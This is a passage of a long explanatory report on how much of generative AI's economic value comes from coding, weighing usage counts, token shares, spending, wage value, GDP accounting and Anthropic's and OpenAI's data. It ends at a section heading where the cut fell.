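# How much of AI's economic value comes from writing code, compared with its other uses

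## What counts as value and what counts as coding

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, code, images or other content on request. People use them to look things up, draft letters, answer customers, plan meals and write software. Code generation, or coding, means using generative AI to write, change, test or debug software, whatever the user's job.

Coding's share of generative AI's economic value is the value of AI used for coding divided by the value of AI used for everything. Nobody publishes either number ready-made. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, has no line item for AI's economic impact, according to its *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Anyone estimating the share therefore has to decide what to count. Value might mean the time AI saves, the money people pay for it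 or the products made with it. Coding might or might not include a biologist writing a script. The total might include free chatbots used at home or only what businesses do. Reasonable people choose differently, and their estimates vary widely.

### Six ways to count value

AI use is the easiest thing to count, whether in messages, sessions, users, or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). AI companies already keep these records, so usage figures are plentiful. But they don't measure value, since a request for a birthday poem and a request to repair a payroll system each count as one message. Counts of users can also vary widely between surveys. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, compares a US Census Bureau survey, in which 17% of firms used AI as of March 2026, with one by the consultancy McKinsey, which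 reported 88% in November 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Census Bureau draws a representative sample of 200,000 American firms, hardly any of them large, while McKinsey's respondents came heavily from big corporations.

Spending is what customers pay in subscriptions and in usage fees for the API, the programming interface that lets companies build a model into their own software. A buyer who pays $10,000 presumably expects at least $10,000 of benefit, so spending gives a minimum for the benefit buyers expect, which message counts don't, though buyers may expect more. Spending also depends on how much computing each answer takes, and a coding agent that works for an hour on one instruction uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question.

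Measuring hours saved comes closer to capturing what AI does for people. The total depends on the task-level gain (the change in speed or output on one kind of task) and on how much time people spend on that task in the first place. Even a large gain on a task that takes ten minutes a week saves little time.

Hours also differ in price. Multiplying the hours saved by hourly pay gives their wage value, assuming a freed hour is worth what the employer pays for it. Wages can also be used to value the work itself, rather than the time saved. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, does this by valuing the work people do on Claude at the US wages of the matching occupations. The average had fallen slightly because people were asking more about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance, whereas early adopters had favoured high-value uses like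 coding. This average reflects the kind of work people bring to Claude and doesn't measure how much time Claude saves them. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic instead used the price of comparable freelance jobs. By that measure, the value of the typical task rose by about 25% from October 2025 to April 2026.

Final output is what a firm sells or releases. Time saved on a task may lead to more final output, slack, or a longer queue at the next stage of work. Pass-through is the share of a task-level gain that shows up in final output, and it may differ between programmers and other workers.

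Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by asking American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up every such tool for a month in exchange for a sum of money. The March 2026 round surveyed 1,908 users. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. A demand curve fitted to the answers gave an average value of $124.50 a month, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The median was only about $11, so a minority who value the tools highly account for most of the total. The true average could be higher, because 12% refused even $500.

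The $172 billion can't be divided into coding and other uses, though, because respondents were valuing access to all the tools at once. About 40% of them used AI for technical help, a category that includes coding and data formatting, and they placed a higher value on access. This shows that coding matters to the total, but not how much. Nearly half the respondents also used AI for work, so adding consumer surplus to the wage value of hours saved would count some of the same benefit twice.

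### What reaches GDP

GDP is the value of final goods and services. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians subtract intermediate inputs, the things a firm buys and uses up in making its product. AI that a firm buys to make something else is generally an intermediate input.

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) includes a coding example. A software design company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, writes a custom program with it and sells the program for $100. GDP goes up by $100, not $125, with the AI provider contributing $25 and the design company $75.

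Counting only the $25 as AI's part leaves out any effect the tool had on the programmers' productivity. Highfill and colleagues place that gain in the design company's profit, where it is "not separately identifiable". Suppose the tool halves the labour in the job and the price stays at $100. The wage cost falls, profit rises by the same amount, and the program adds as much to total output as it would have before. Total output rises only when the programmers use the time saved for other work.

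Software can add to GDP without being sold. When a telecommunications company builds its own customer-service application, for example, the accounts might record $50 of research and $50 of software as investment, which raises GDP by $100. This rule matters for coding because programmers at banks and retailers do a lot of this work. But statisticians often value such assets at what they cost to produce, and Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that this method breaks down once AI makes content at almost no cost to the user. A program that took half the hours to write may be recorded at about half the dollar value, even though it does the same job, unless the price index accounts for the difference.

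National accounts mostly don't record free use of AI as consumption. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures for May 2025 of 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and some 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% of users made a payment that statisticians could record. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, work out how the accounts would change if they included free services. They treat a free chatbot as marketing for the paid version and value it at its cost of production rather than by consumer surplus. Under this method, household use of a free chatbot raises GDP, while a salesperson's use of one to translate a customer's question changes the firm's measured inputs but not GDP. By the same logic, a free chatbot that helps a professional programmer find a bug would add nothing to GDP directly, but one that helps a teenager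 with a hobby game would.

Arora (2026), the director of the BEA, promised to publish experimental statistics within the year on the size of the American AI economy. They cover the production of AI, through data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. He treats where people use AI and how it affects productivity as separate measurement problems, and coding's share of AI's economic value depends on both.

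### What counts as coding

The word can refer to an occupation, a task or a product.

Coding can be defined by occupation, as the work that programmers and software developers do for a living. Wage statistics are reported by occupation, so this is the natural definition for estimates based on pay. It counts the emails programmers write but not the code written by people in other jobs.

Coding as a task includes code written by anyone, whatever their occupation. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists about coding agents in early 2026, and none of them is a programmer by occupation. Its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people partly examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. It is easy to mix tasks and occupations in one comparison. Anthropic (2025) reported very disproportionate use of Claude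 by workers in computer-related occupations, but it based this on conversations about computer-related tasks, which were far more common than the number of people in those jobs would predict. Some of those conversations may well have come from people in other jobs.

Defined by product, coding is whatever people do in coding tools such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI's Codex. Spending figures tend to use this definition because revenue is reported by product. It was a decent approximation when people used these tools only for coding. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that they mainly made things like reports and spreadsheets. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual non-developer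 users grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Within OpenAI, the average lawyer or recruiter produced more than 85% of their output tokens in Codex, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (2026). OpenAI is not a typical employer, but sales figures for Codex clearly include a good deal of work unrelated to software.

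Counting only coding products also misses the code that many people get from a general chatbot and paste in. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of developers, excludes chatbots because their use is not specific to coding. It also excludes "vibe coding" products such as Replit and Lovable because they are mainly for people who are not developers.

### From autocomplete to release

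Demirer and colleagues sort coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely adopted autocomplete tool based on a language model. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, take a written instruction, edit several files, run tests and correct their own work while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents complete an assigned task alone. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer assigns it an item from the project's to-do list, and it works on a machine in the cloud and notifies the developer when there is something to review. The line between interactive and autonomous agents has blurred, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way. In practice, the two differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises.

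A developer writes lines of code and groups related changes into a commit, a saved step that can be reversed later. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main program. The team periodically packages the project as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

AI coding tools help at different stages between writing a line of code and releasing software. Autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines. An interactive agent writes lines and edits files, and can make commits and pull requests easier by summarising the changes. An autonomous agent produces whole pull requests. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, none of these tools takes over the release. "More code" can therefore mean different things depending on which stage is measured. In their data on more than 100,000 developers, adopting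 all three generations of tools led to 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. They attribute the gap to the human work of reviewing and launching.

### One firm, six shares

A hypothetical firm has ten programmers and 90 other staff. In a month they send 10,000 messages to AI systems, 2,000 of them from the programmers. The programmers account for $6,000 of the $10,000 AI bill because their agents run for a long time on each instruction. AI saves the staff 400 hours, of which 140 are the programmers'. That is 14 hours for each programmer and just under three for each of the others. An hour of a programmer's time costs $80, and an hour of anyone else's costs $40.

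In wages, the programmers' 140 hours are worth $11,200 and the other 260 hours are worth $10,400. Suppose that a fifth of the coding gain reaches the firm's output, against three fifths of the gain elsewhere. The fifth is near the result of Demirer and colleagues, who found that releases rose a sixth as much as commits. The three fifths is only a placeholder for the calculation.

Consumer surplus applies to people using AI for themselves, so it has no exact equivalent for firms. The closest equivalent for a firm is the wage value left after subtracting what it pays for AI.

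| Monthly measure | Whole firm | Programmers | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| AI bill | $10,000 | $6,000 | 60% |
| Hours saved | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Wage value of hours saved | $21,600 | $11,200 | 52% |
| Gain that reaches output | $8,480 | $2,240 | 26% |
| Wage value minus AI bill | $11,600 | $5,200 | 45% |

The drop from 52% to 26% comes entirely from the difference in pass-through. If *w* is coding's share of the wage value, *p* the pass-through for coding and *q* the pass-through for other work, then coding's share of output is *wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*). Only the ratio of *p* to *q* matters. If both were a fifth, coding's share would still be 52%, though the firm would get much less output from its AI.

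On these numbers, the programmers' AI costs $6,000 and adds $2,240 to output. A finance director who looked only at output would cancel it, while one who looked at wages would buy more. Buying more might be right if the programmers spend the freed hours on work that output figures omit or record late, such as cleaning up old code.

The table classifies messages by the sender's occupation. Suppose 500 of the programmers' messages were about emails and holiday plans, and 1,500 of the messages from other staff asked for scripts or spreadsheet macros. Counted by task, coding would then account for 3,000 messages, or 30% of the total instead of 20%.

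## How much AI use is coding

Several AI companies have used their own usage data to estimate how much of their products' use concerns code. The share is about 4% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans. On Claude, it is about a third or about a sixth of conversations, depending on what Anthropic counts. For business use measured in tokens, it can exceed 60%. The estimates differ mostly because the products have different users and the companies count different things.

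### How a usage study works

The company draws a sample of conversations and uses a language model to match each one to the closest task on a fixed list, usually taken from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Then the company counts the matches. A conversation about a crashing web page might match a task that O*NET lists for web developers, which adds one to the total for "computer and mathematical" occupations. Researchers see only the totals, not the conversations.

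*Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that companies match conversations to O*NET in different ways. Anthropic has Claude place each conversation in a three-level grouping of O*NET tasks, then reports the tasks and the occupations they belong to. OpenAI and Microsoft match each conversation to one of O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and are shared by different occupations. OpenAI also uses 24 categories of its own, including computer programming. So Anthropic's headline figure covers everything that resembles the work of computing occupations, including IT support and statistics, while OpenAI's covers only programming.

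Neither figure shows who wrote the messages, so a student debugging homework looks much like a professional debugging a payroll system. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic partly addressed this by asking Claude a fixed set of questions about each transcript, including whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Anthropic's estimate of national productivity gains also relies on these classifications.

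The models seem to classify fairly well. When Anthropic compared its classifications of Claude Code sessions with automatic records of file changes, the records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions classified as writing or changing code. The choice of categories probably matters more than classification errors.

### Claude

For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, and from its API between 5 and 12 February. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of the Claude.ai conversations. The share of these tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API since August 2025. Anthropic attributes part of the shift to coding moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, whose traffic runs through the API.

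New users also changed the mix. Personal conversations grew from 35% of Claude.ai use in November to 42% in February, and the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. An influx of people asking about sports and home repairs lowers coding's share even if nobody codes less. For example, if 40 of every 100 conversations are about coding, and the other 60 grow to 74 while coding stays at 40, coding's share drops from 40% to 35%.

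In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that labels each conversation by the main thing Claude produced, using more than 30 types such as an explanation, a report or an app. It covers ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, but not Claude Code. Code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, made up about a sixth of these conversations, compared with 17% for explanations, 15% for documents and reports, and 11% for guidance.

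In the same edition, computing occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage, nearly twice the share that ended in code. Some of the gap may reflect Claude Code sessions, if the 30% includes them. Some probably comes from conversations about software that don't produce code, such as when a programmer asks why a database query is slow or requests a design plan. These tasks are part of a programmer's job, so the one-sixth share that ended in code looks too low as a measure of how much chat helps with coding. The 30% is probably too high, because it includes computing work that isn't coding. As of mid-November, Anthropic had last updated the index on 26 June.

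### ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted ChatGPT conversations by topic. The sample contained 1.58 million messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, while writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, National Review reported.

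By the end of the period, more than 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. Even if every programming message had been for work, programming would have made up only about a seventh of work messages, well behind writing.

OpenAI's later ChatGPT figures don't show whether coding has grown. The update for the first quarter of 2026 leaves out Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work towards coding agents. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, multimedia was the fastest-growing use in mid-2026, at 7.8% of messages, nearly double programming's share in the 2025 study.

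Technical work is more common on business accounts. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, each six months after adopting ChatGPT Enterprise. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did some "technical digital work", a category wider than programming. These figures count anyone who did such work even once that week, so they can't be compared with shares of messages.

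### Why the two companies differ

Some of the gap between 35% and 4.2% exists because Anthropic's category is much wider than OpenAI's. But the narrower count from June 2026, about a sixth of conversations, is still four times OpenAI's figure. Coding agents don't explain the rest, because both figures mostly leave them out.

The main reason is probably that people who want help with code tend to choose Claude. According to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding use and 7% of use overall. ChatGPT is the main assistant for 39% of coding use, and Google's Gemini for 15%. So ChatGPT may well handle more coding than Claude, even though coding is a small part of what its users do.

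In the September 2025 edition of its index, Anthropic found that coding made up a larger share of Claude use in countries where fewer people used Claude. The first people to adopt a new tool are often technical, and their share of users shrinks as other people join. ChatGPT, with more than a billion users, is much further along in that process.

Calculating coding's share of use across the industry would require weighting each product by its size, and the companies don't publish comparable counts. As an illustration, suppose ChatGPT handled ten conversations for every one on Claude.ai. With coding at 4.2% of ChatGPT use and 35% of Claude.ai use, and treating messages and conversations alike, coding would be about 7% of the combined total. If the ratio were three to one, it would be about 12%. Most plausible ratios put the share closer to ChatGPT's than to Claude's, at least for consumer chat.

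### Conversations, calls and tokens

Data on consumer chat leave out the tools that programmers increasingly use, and including them makes it harder to decide what to count. Chat use is naturally counted in conversations or messages, but an agent makes many requests to the model for a single instruction.

In its March 2026 index, Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits coding work into small API calls, each with its own task label. One job can therefore be counted many times and appear as several kinds of task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions, found that people typically sent about four prompts in a session and that each prompt set off about ten actions. If each action needed its own API call, a typical session would count about forty times, compared with once for a single question.

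Counting conversations understates coding's share of AI use, because a single instruction can now stand for a day's work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people gave to Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

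Tokens reflect the size of the job better, and they change the picture completely. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026:

| Type of user | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Codex's share of tokens only roughly indicates coding's share, since people also use Codex for other work and ChatGPT for code. But all three groups use Codex more for software work than for anything else, so coding probably accounts for a large part of business users' tokens, even though fewer than one in five of them used Codex.

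Codex's share also depends on whether it is averaged across users or calculated from their combined tokens, which shows where the computing goes. The average engineer on a business plan produced 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex, yet Codex produced 88.3% of the tokens for engineers as a group. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 50,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex accounts for 50,000 of the 59,000 tokens, or 85%. Legal departments show a similar gap, with Codex producing 1.9% of the average user's tokens and 17.6% of the total.

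Tokens might be a reasonable proxy for value if people used more of them on more valuable work. Anthropic found some support for this in its June data on work conversations. Conversations matching the tasks of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as those matching the tasks of editors, who earn about $37. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. If tokens measure value, an app is worth at least fifteen explanations.

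The number of tokens used for a task isn't generally a good measure of its economic value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about a drug interaction may be worth more than a thousand lines of code. Code takes a lot of text to write, and a coding agent uses more tokens each time it rereads a file or retries a failed test.

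Agents can also produce more than anyone has time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Tokens that nobody reads or runs add to usage and cost, but it is hard to see how they add value.

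Token counts are a good guide to computing costs, and they help to explain why coding products can bring in so much revenue from so few users. But they almost certainly overstate coding's share of the benefit.

### Coding by people who are not programmers

Usage data give some idea of how much coding happens outside programming jobs. At OpenAI, over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, measured in output tokens. OpenAI's staff have unlimited access and plenty of colleagues to ask, so this share is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical office would see. There are signs of the same pattern elsewhere, though. In the ChatGPT Enterprise data, nearly half of active users did technical digital work in a week, while engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of active users at the average firm. Some of this difference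 may arise because many users' job titles were missing.

People can also use AI for tasks that aren't typical of their jobs. Managers were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks were only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other tasks, some of which are likely coding.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code used a classifier to infer the user's occupation from clues such as file names, legal filings or clinical data. The classifier was instructed not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job, and it could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Computing occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media. Among the rest, management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest.

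People outside software-related occupations do nearly as well as software professionals when they code with AI. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related occupations were verified successes, against 29% of those by everyone else. However, Anthropic can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. A lawyer and a software engineer may also ask for different things, and a small script is easier to get right than a change to a large system.

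### Does a lawyer's script count as coding or as law?

If a lawyer uses Claude Code to write a script that flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts, Anthropic's classifier puts the session under legal occupations, even though the task is coding. The benefit is faster contract review, so it will appear as a gain in legal services in any statistics by industry.

An estimate of what AI's ability to write code is worth should count the lawyer's session as coding, because the lawyer wanted a working program and could not have had it without a tool that writes one. An estimate based on programmers' pay will leave out this benefit, and one based on lawyers' pay may include it without showing that it came from code. Adding an estimate by task to an estimate by occupation could count it twice.

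Data analysis is harder to classify. Anthropic's study of researchers, published in November 2026, found that analysing data made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A biologist who asks for a chart may get one made with fifty lines of Python that she never looks at. Agents write code for many tasks, including formatting documents and renaming files. If all of that counted as coding, nearly everything an agent does would be coding, and the category would stop being useful.

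OpenAI has a sensible rule for classifying Codex requests. Johnston and colleagues classify each request by the outcome the user asked for, regardless of the tools the agent used. Under that rule, the lawyer's script is coding, because the lawyer asked for a script, and the biologist's chart is data analysis.

Even in Claude Code, coding could be anywhere from about 56% to 87% of use, depending on what counts as coding. People spent about 56% of sessions writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. They spent another 17% operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, and 14% planning a change or understanding an existing system. The remaining 13% produced analysis or prose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%.

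Some people outside software companies now build programs instead of buying them. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in mid-2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) point out in *The Customer Is the Builder* that these answers don't establish how much spending the organisations avoided or how reliable the replacements are. Someone also has to check, host and fix the software, which can easily cost more than a subscription. When a replacement is reliable, though, the price of the product it replaced gives some indication of what the code was worth.

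### Pricing a session

Anthropic has tried to value Claude Code use directly. A model estimates a freelance price for each session, and Anthropic calibrates the estimates against a public set of real job postings. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated price rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. This method improves on counting tokens because a short session that solves an expensive problem gets a high price.

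The study also has weaknesses, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Sessions match job postings only roughly, and freelance rates differ from the cost of salaried work. Anthropic therefore uses the prices to compare tasks over time and doesn't take the dollar amounts literally. The study also leaves out automated use, in which a program rather than a person starts Claude Code, and Anthropic describes that as a substantial share of activity.

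Another problem is that a freelancer's price measures the whole job, but AI contributes only the improvement over what the user would otherwise have done. An engineer who could have fixed a bug in ten minutes saves at most ten minutes by using AI, whatever a freelancer would have charged. The freelance price is a better guide when the user could not have done the job, but only if the job was worth that price to them, and people use coding agents to build many things they would never have paid anyone to build.

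We also can't use these prices to calculate coding's share of AI's value, because Anthropic priced only Claude Code sessions. It would have to price chat conversations in the same way, and some of those, such as advice about a difficult email to a landlord, have no obvious freelance rate.

### How much code AI writes

The most widely quoted figures on AI and coding are for the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approve the code before Google uses it.

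Surveys give different numbers because they ask different questions, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 979 developers and managers who already used AI at work. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, though "significantly assisted" could cover a great deal. New Relic, a software monitoring company, commissioned a survey of 200 American technology managers at larger companies that already used AI for software. Two thirds of them put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%, including code that AI had only refactored (reorganised without changing what it does).

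These are estimates from memory, and Google has its own definition of AI-generated code, so averaging them would not give a figure for the industry. Researchers have also used a detector to look for AI-generated Python code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. This method doesn't rely on memory.

Even a perfect measurement of AI's share of code would show how much people use AI to write code, not how much value that adds. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a month by hand, then starts using an agent that adds 3,000 lines of repetitive tests and duplicated functions nobody needed. AI now writes 75% of the team's code, but the team produces nothing more of use. Another team lets AI write 3,000 of the 4,000 lines it would have written anyway and uses the time saved to build a second product. AI's share is 75% there too, because the percentage counts lines and ignores both the hours saved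 and what the software does.

It also doesn't show how coding compares with other uses of AI. A bank could have AI write three quarters of its code and still get most of its gains from AI in its call centres.

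## How much AI spending goes to coding

Spending allows a programmer's coding agent and a sales team's chatbot subscriptions to be compared in dollars, but there is no single figure for coding's share. Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, not counting other companies' coding tools that run on Claude. Figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures put coding at either 55% or 11% of business spending on AI in 2025, depending on which spending total is used.

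### What a payment shows

Buyers expect a benefit worth at least what they pay, but two buyers who pay the same price can gain very different amounts. Suppose a programmer's $200-a-month Claude plan saves work worth $800 a month, and a marketing manager's identical plan saves work worth $250. Coding then accounts for half of the spending but 76% of the benefit.

Spending can also fall while the benefit stays the same. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A firm that gave the new model the same tasks would get the same work for about 40% less, and would have to give it about two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

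The buyer may also be wrong about what the spending is worth. An agent that uses $40 of tokens failing to fix a bug adds as much to Anthropic's revenue as one that uses $40 fixing it. Such mistakes are more likely when customers pay for the tokens they use than when they pay a flat subscription, because they may not know what a job will cost until the agent has finished it. A firm might also buy 500 seats for three months mainly to find out whether anyone needs them, and until it cancels, its payments look the same as a satisfied customer's.

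Repeat spending is better evidence. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026. This means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they were then, which is hard to explain if most of them were only experimenting. However, much of the increase could come from a few very large accounts, and the figure doesn't separate coding from other work.

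*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this came from distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another one, rather than from ordinary use.

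### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus that an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Programmers are central to Anthropic's business, so the prospectus is a natural place to look for coding's share of revenue.

The prospectus gives no such share. In the revenue note, Anthropic divides its sales by how customers pay and not by product or purpose. Press and analyst accounts of the 300-page filing don't report a coding share from anywhere else in it either. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's reading of the filing, gives the split for 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Sacra gives it for the first nine months of 2026:

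| Period | Usage-based revenue | Subscription revenue | Usage-based share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 83% |
| January to June 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 80% |
| January to September 2026 | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 79% |

Both columns mix coding with other uses. Usage-based revenue includes payments from companies that make coding tools, but also from retailers that run customer-service bots on Claude. Subscribers can use their allowance for chat or for Claude Code. If someone on the $20 Pro plan asks for recipes most evenings and builds a small app one weekend, there is no obviously right way to divide the $20. Dividing by tokens would assign nearly all of it to coding, while dividing by days of use would assign very little.

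Anthropic describes its products separately in the filing, including the Claude Platform for companies building on its models, Claude Code, and the office agent Cowork. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026 and reports that people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. If that continues, coding's share of Anthropic's revenue could fall even while its coding revenue grows.

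Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026. They paid $26.1 billion in total, or 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of around $230 each. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue therefore depends mostly on what the 11,900 largest customers do with Claude, which a survey of typical users would miss.

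Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two unnamed customers each provided 12%, or about $550 million, according to a leaked draft of the prospectus described by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some investors had earlier guessed that the two biggest customers were Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot. The guess is reasonable because both offer Claude models to their users, but nobody has confirmed it.

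The prospectus's best evidence on coding is its data on spending per person. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, spent an average of less than $75 a month if they didn't use Claude Code. According to 极客公园, the top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, which would be something under $1,500 a month.

This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is for most people, because it sets the heaviest coding users against the average of everyone else. The heaviest users of ordinary chat surely spend more than $75 too. It also leaves out the other 95% of Claude Code users, whose spending matters a great deal for the total. Imagine an organisation with 1,000 users, 300 of whom use Claude Code:

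- The 700 people who don't use Claude Code spend $75 each, or $52,500 a month.
- The top 5% of Claude Code users, 15 people, spend $1,500 each, or $22,500.
- The other 285 Claude Code users spend an unknown amount.

Claude Code users, who are fewer than a third of all users, account for 46% of the bill if those 285 people spend $75 each, like their colleagues, and 67% if they spend $300 each. Even an exact figure would overstate spending on coding, because the bills of Claude Code users also cover their emails and reports.

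### Claude Code in February 2026

When Anthropic announced a $30 billion fundraising round on 12 February 2026, it said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Run-rate revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* gives $14 billion as the run-rate for the whole company, so Claude Code made up about 18% of the total.

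Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly. Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). If Claude Code's run-rate more than doubled between then and February, it started below $1.25 billion, or under 14% of the total. It then contributed at least $1.25 billion of the $5 billion that Anthropic added in those six weeks, or at least a quarter of the growth.

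Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue has to be calculated from figures for the same month. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the prospectus was public, an analyst still cites Claude Code's $2.5 billion run-rate from February alongside a company run-rate of $65 billion. Dividing one by the other gives a misleading 4%, because Claude Code had almost certainly grown a lot since February. The analyst calls it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

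Even in February, 18% was too low an estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. A programmer who uses Claude through Cursor pays Cursor, and Cursor pays Anthropic for the tokens. That payment is API revenue and doesn't count towards Claude Code. The same is true of GitHub Copilot and of any company that has built its own coding tool on Claude.

If investors are right that the two customers are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and each still paid 12% of Anthropic's revenue in February, coding's share would be 18% plus 24%, or 42%. But no customer was above 10% over the first nine months of 2026, so a better upper figure for the two together is 20%, which brings coding's share to 38%. Including smaller coding tools would raise the share, while excluding non-coding work in Claude Code would lower it, since about 13% of sessions produced analysis or prose. A share between 25% and 45% seems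 likely for early 2026, though this range depends heavily on the guess about the two customers' names.

### One survey, two shares

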